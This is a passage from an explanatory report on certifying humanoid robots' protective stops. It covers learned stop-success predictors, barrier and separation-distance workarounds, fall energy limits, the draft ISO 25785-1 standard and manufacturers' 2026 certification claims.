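*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a fallback for states in which the robot can no longer stop. Two networks predict whether a trained stop controller will succeed. If either predicts that success is too unlikely, the robot switches to a damping mode, in which the motors only resist movement and the robot sinks to the floor.

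In simulation, the stop controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human movement. Its success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second. The two networks wrongly approved a stop in 3.89% of the unstoppable states, and 99.78% of the stops they approved succeeded. If both figures refer to the same starting states, the networks would also have rejected a stop, and let the robot fall, in about a third of the cases where it could have stopped. One failure in about 450 approved stops is good for a research system but far from the rate PL d requires.

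### Ways around the gap

Agility Robotics keeps all its deployed humanoids behind physical barriers. If the barrier is beyond the reach of a fall, most falls damage equipment rather than injure people. A lock can keep the gate closed until the robot is sitting with its power off. However, barriers take up space and reduce flexibility. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says a warehouse cannot hold 150 robots if each one needs its own walls.

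An integrator could replace the barrier with distance and accept that the robot falls. Suppose the safety chain cuts the power within 0.25 seconds and the robot takes another second to topple and come to rest. A person walks 2.0 metres in those 1.25 seconds. Adding 1.3 metres for the robot's height, 0.13 for the curtain and 0.13 for the robot's walking gives a separation distance of about 3.6 metres. Cutting the power this way would be an ordinary category 0 stop with contactors on the robot, so engineers could calculate its PFHd. Each stop might damage the robot, so the design suits places where people rarely approach.

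A wide wheeled base avoids the problem if the robot stays upright without power. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar machines on wheels. On a flat factory floor, a wheeled base is probably the easiest way to get a robot certified, although the robot cannot climb stairs and needs wider aisles.

Ding and colleagues want to work towards a certified reaction on the robot itself. Their next steps include a safety-rated onboard computer, an analysis of how the stop behaves when parts fail, and a model of the stopping motion. Suitable computers are becoming available, such as NVIDIA's IGX Thor module, which the company describes as having a separate safety processor capable of SIL 3.

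Running the balance software on a safety-rated processor does not show that the software will place the robot's feet correctly. The G1 has 29 joints, so its state includes 58 joint angles and speeds, as well as the tilt and motion of its body. Apart from proofs for monotone systems, the largest proof described earlier covered ten state variables. A more realistic goal may be to certify a controller that only lowers the robot into a crouch from a slow walk.

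Other researchers try to make falls less harmful, and a better fall controller could replace Long and colleagues' damping mode. Protecting a person nearby is harder than protecting the robot. A 35-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor releases up to 240 joules when it falls. The contact model in ISO/TS 15066 allows a person's chest to absorb about 1.6 joules in a brief impact, which is 0.7% of the energy of the fall. Low weight, padding and folding knees help, but a person probably still has to stay out of the way.

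### The planned standard, ISO 25785-1

Existing standards leave out robots that balance. ISO explains in its proposal for a new standard that the driverless truck standard excludes them, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is still a committee draft at stage 30.20, in which committee members review the text. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels. The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover robots that people ride, wear or steer entirely manually, or dangerous loads such as molten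 metal.

Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 will cover its integration into an application. Someone who installs a certified humanoid beside a conveyor may therefore have to wait for Part 2 or assess the cell without it. The scope of Part 1 requires designers to address all significant hazards but does not specify whether a balanced stance counts as a safe state or what evidence a balance controller would need.

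Work on the standard began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, which takes part in the working group. The three-year schedule would mean publication in mid-2028. A European version is also planned, and DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records a project that began in March 2026. If the Commission later lists that version under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers who follow it will gain a presumption of conformity.

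Several other standards for humanoids deal mainly with performance. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports on an international standard for testing legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. The Chinese standards that take effect in April include a 90% success rate for picking up rigid objects with one arm. A robot can pass such tests without any evidence about how often its protective stop fails. China plans at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, and Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists safety governance among the subjects.

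### What manufacturers said about certification in 2026

Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and says the robot can work near people without barriers. Claims Journal reports that it uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. The company has announced this as a design goal and has not announced a certificate. In November, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) described Digit 5 as still in development.

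The certification work had begun by June. Quartz (2026) reported that Digit would go through an NVIDIA laboratory before Agility Robotics sought final certification from a third party. According to NVIDIA, the laboratory inspects Digit's safety software and AI components against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. NVIDIA also supplies Digit's computer, so the outside certifier's judgement will carry more weight than the laboratory's.

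Digit 5 also needs evidence that its AI can detect people and that the robot can stop without falling on them. No existing certificate covers both functions.

Agility Robotics reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if no dangerous failures occurred, 65,000 hours would only be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the dangerous failure rate is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 46 times the PL d limit. The robots also worked behind barriers, where nobody tested whether they could share a space with people.

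In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to leave their enclosures within 18 months, while safety standards for such use are far from ready. That deadline would fall in April 2028, a few months before ISO 25785-1 is due. Research on standards is also limited. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

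The Italian company Generative Bionics has a slower timetable. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) reports that its humanoid has safety controls independent of its AI, and that shipyard tests will begin in early 2027. Commercial launch should follow between 2028 and 2030, and Part 1 of the standard may exist by then. Until it does, manufacturers who sell robots for shared spaces will have to justify the balanced stop through their own risk assessment.
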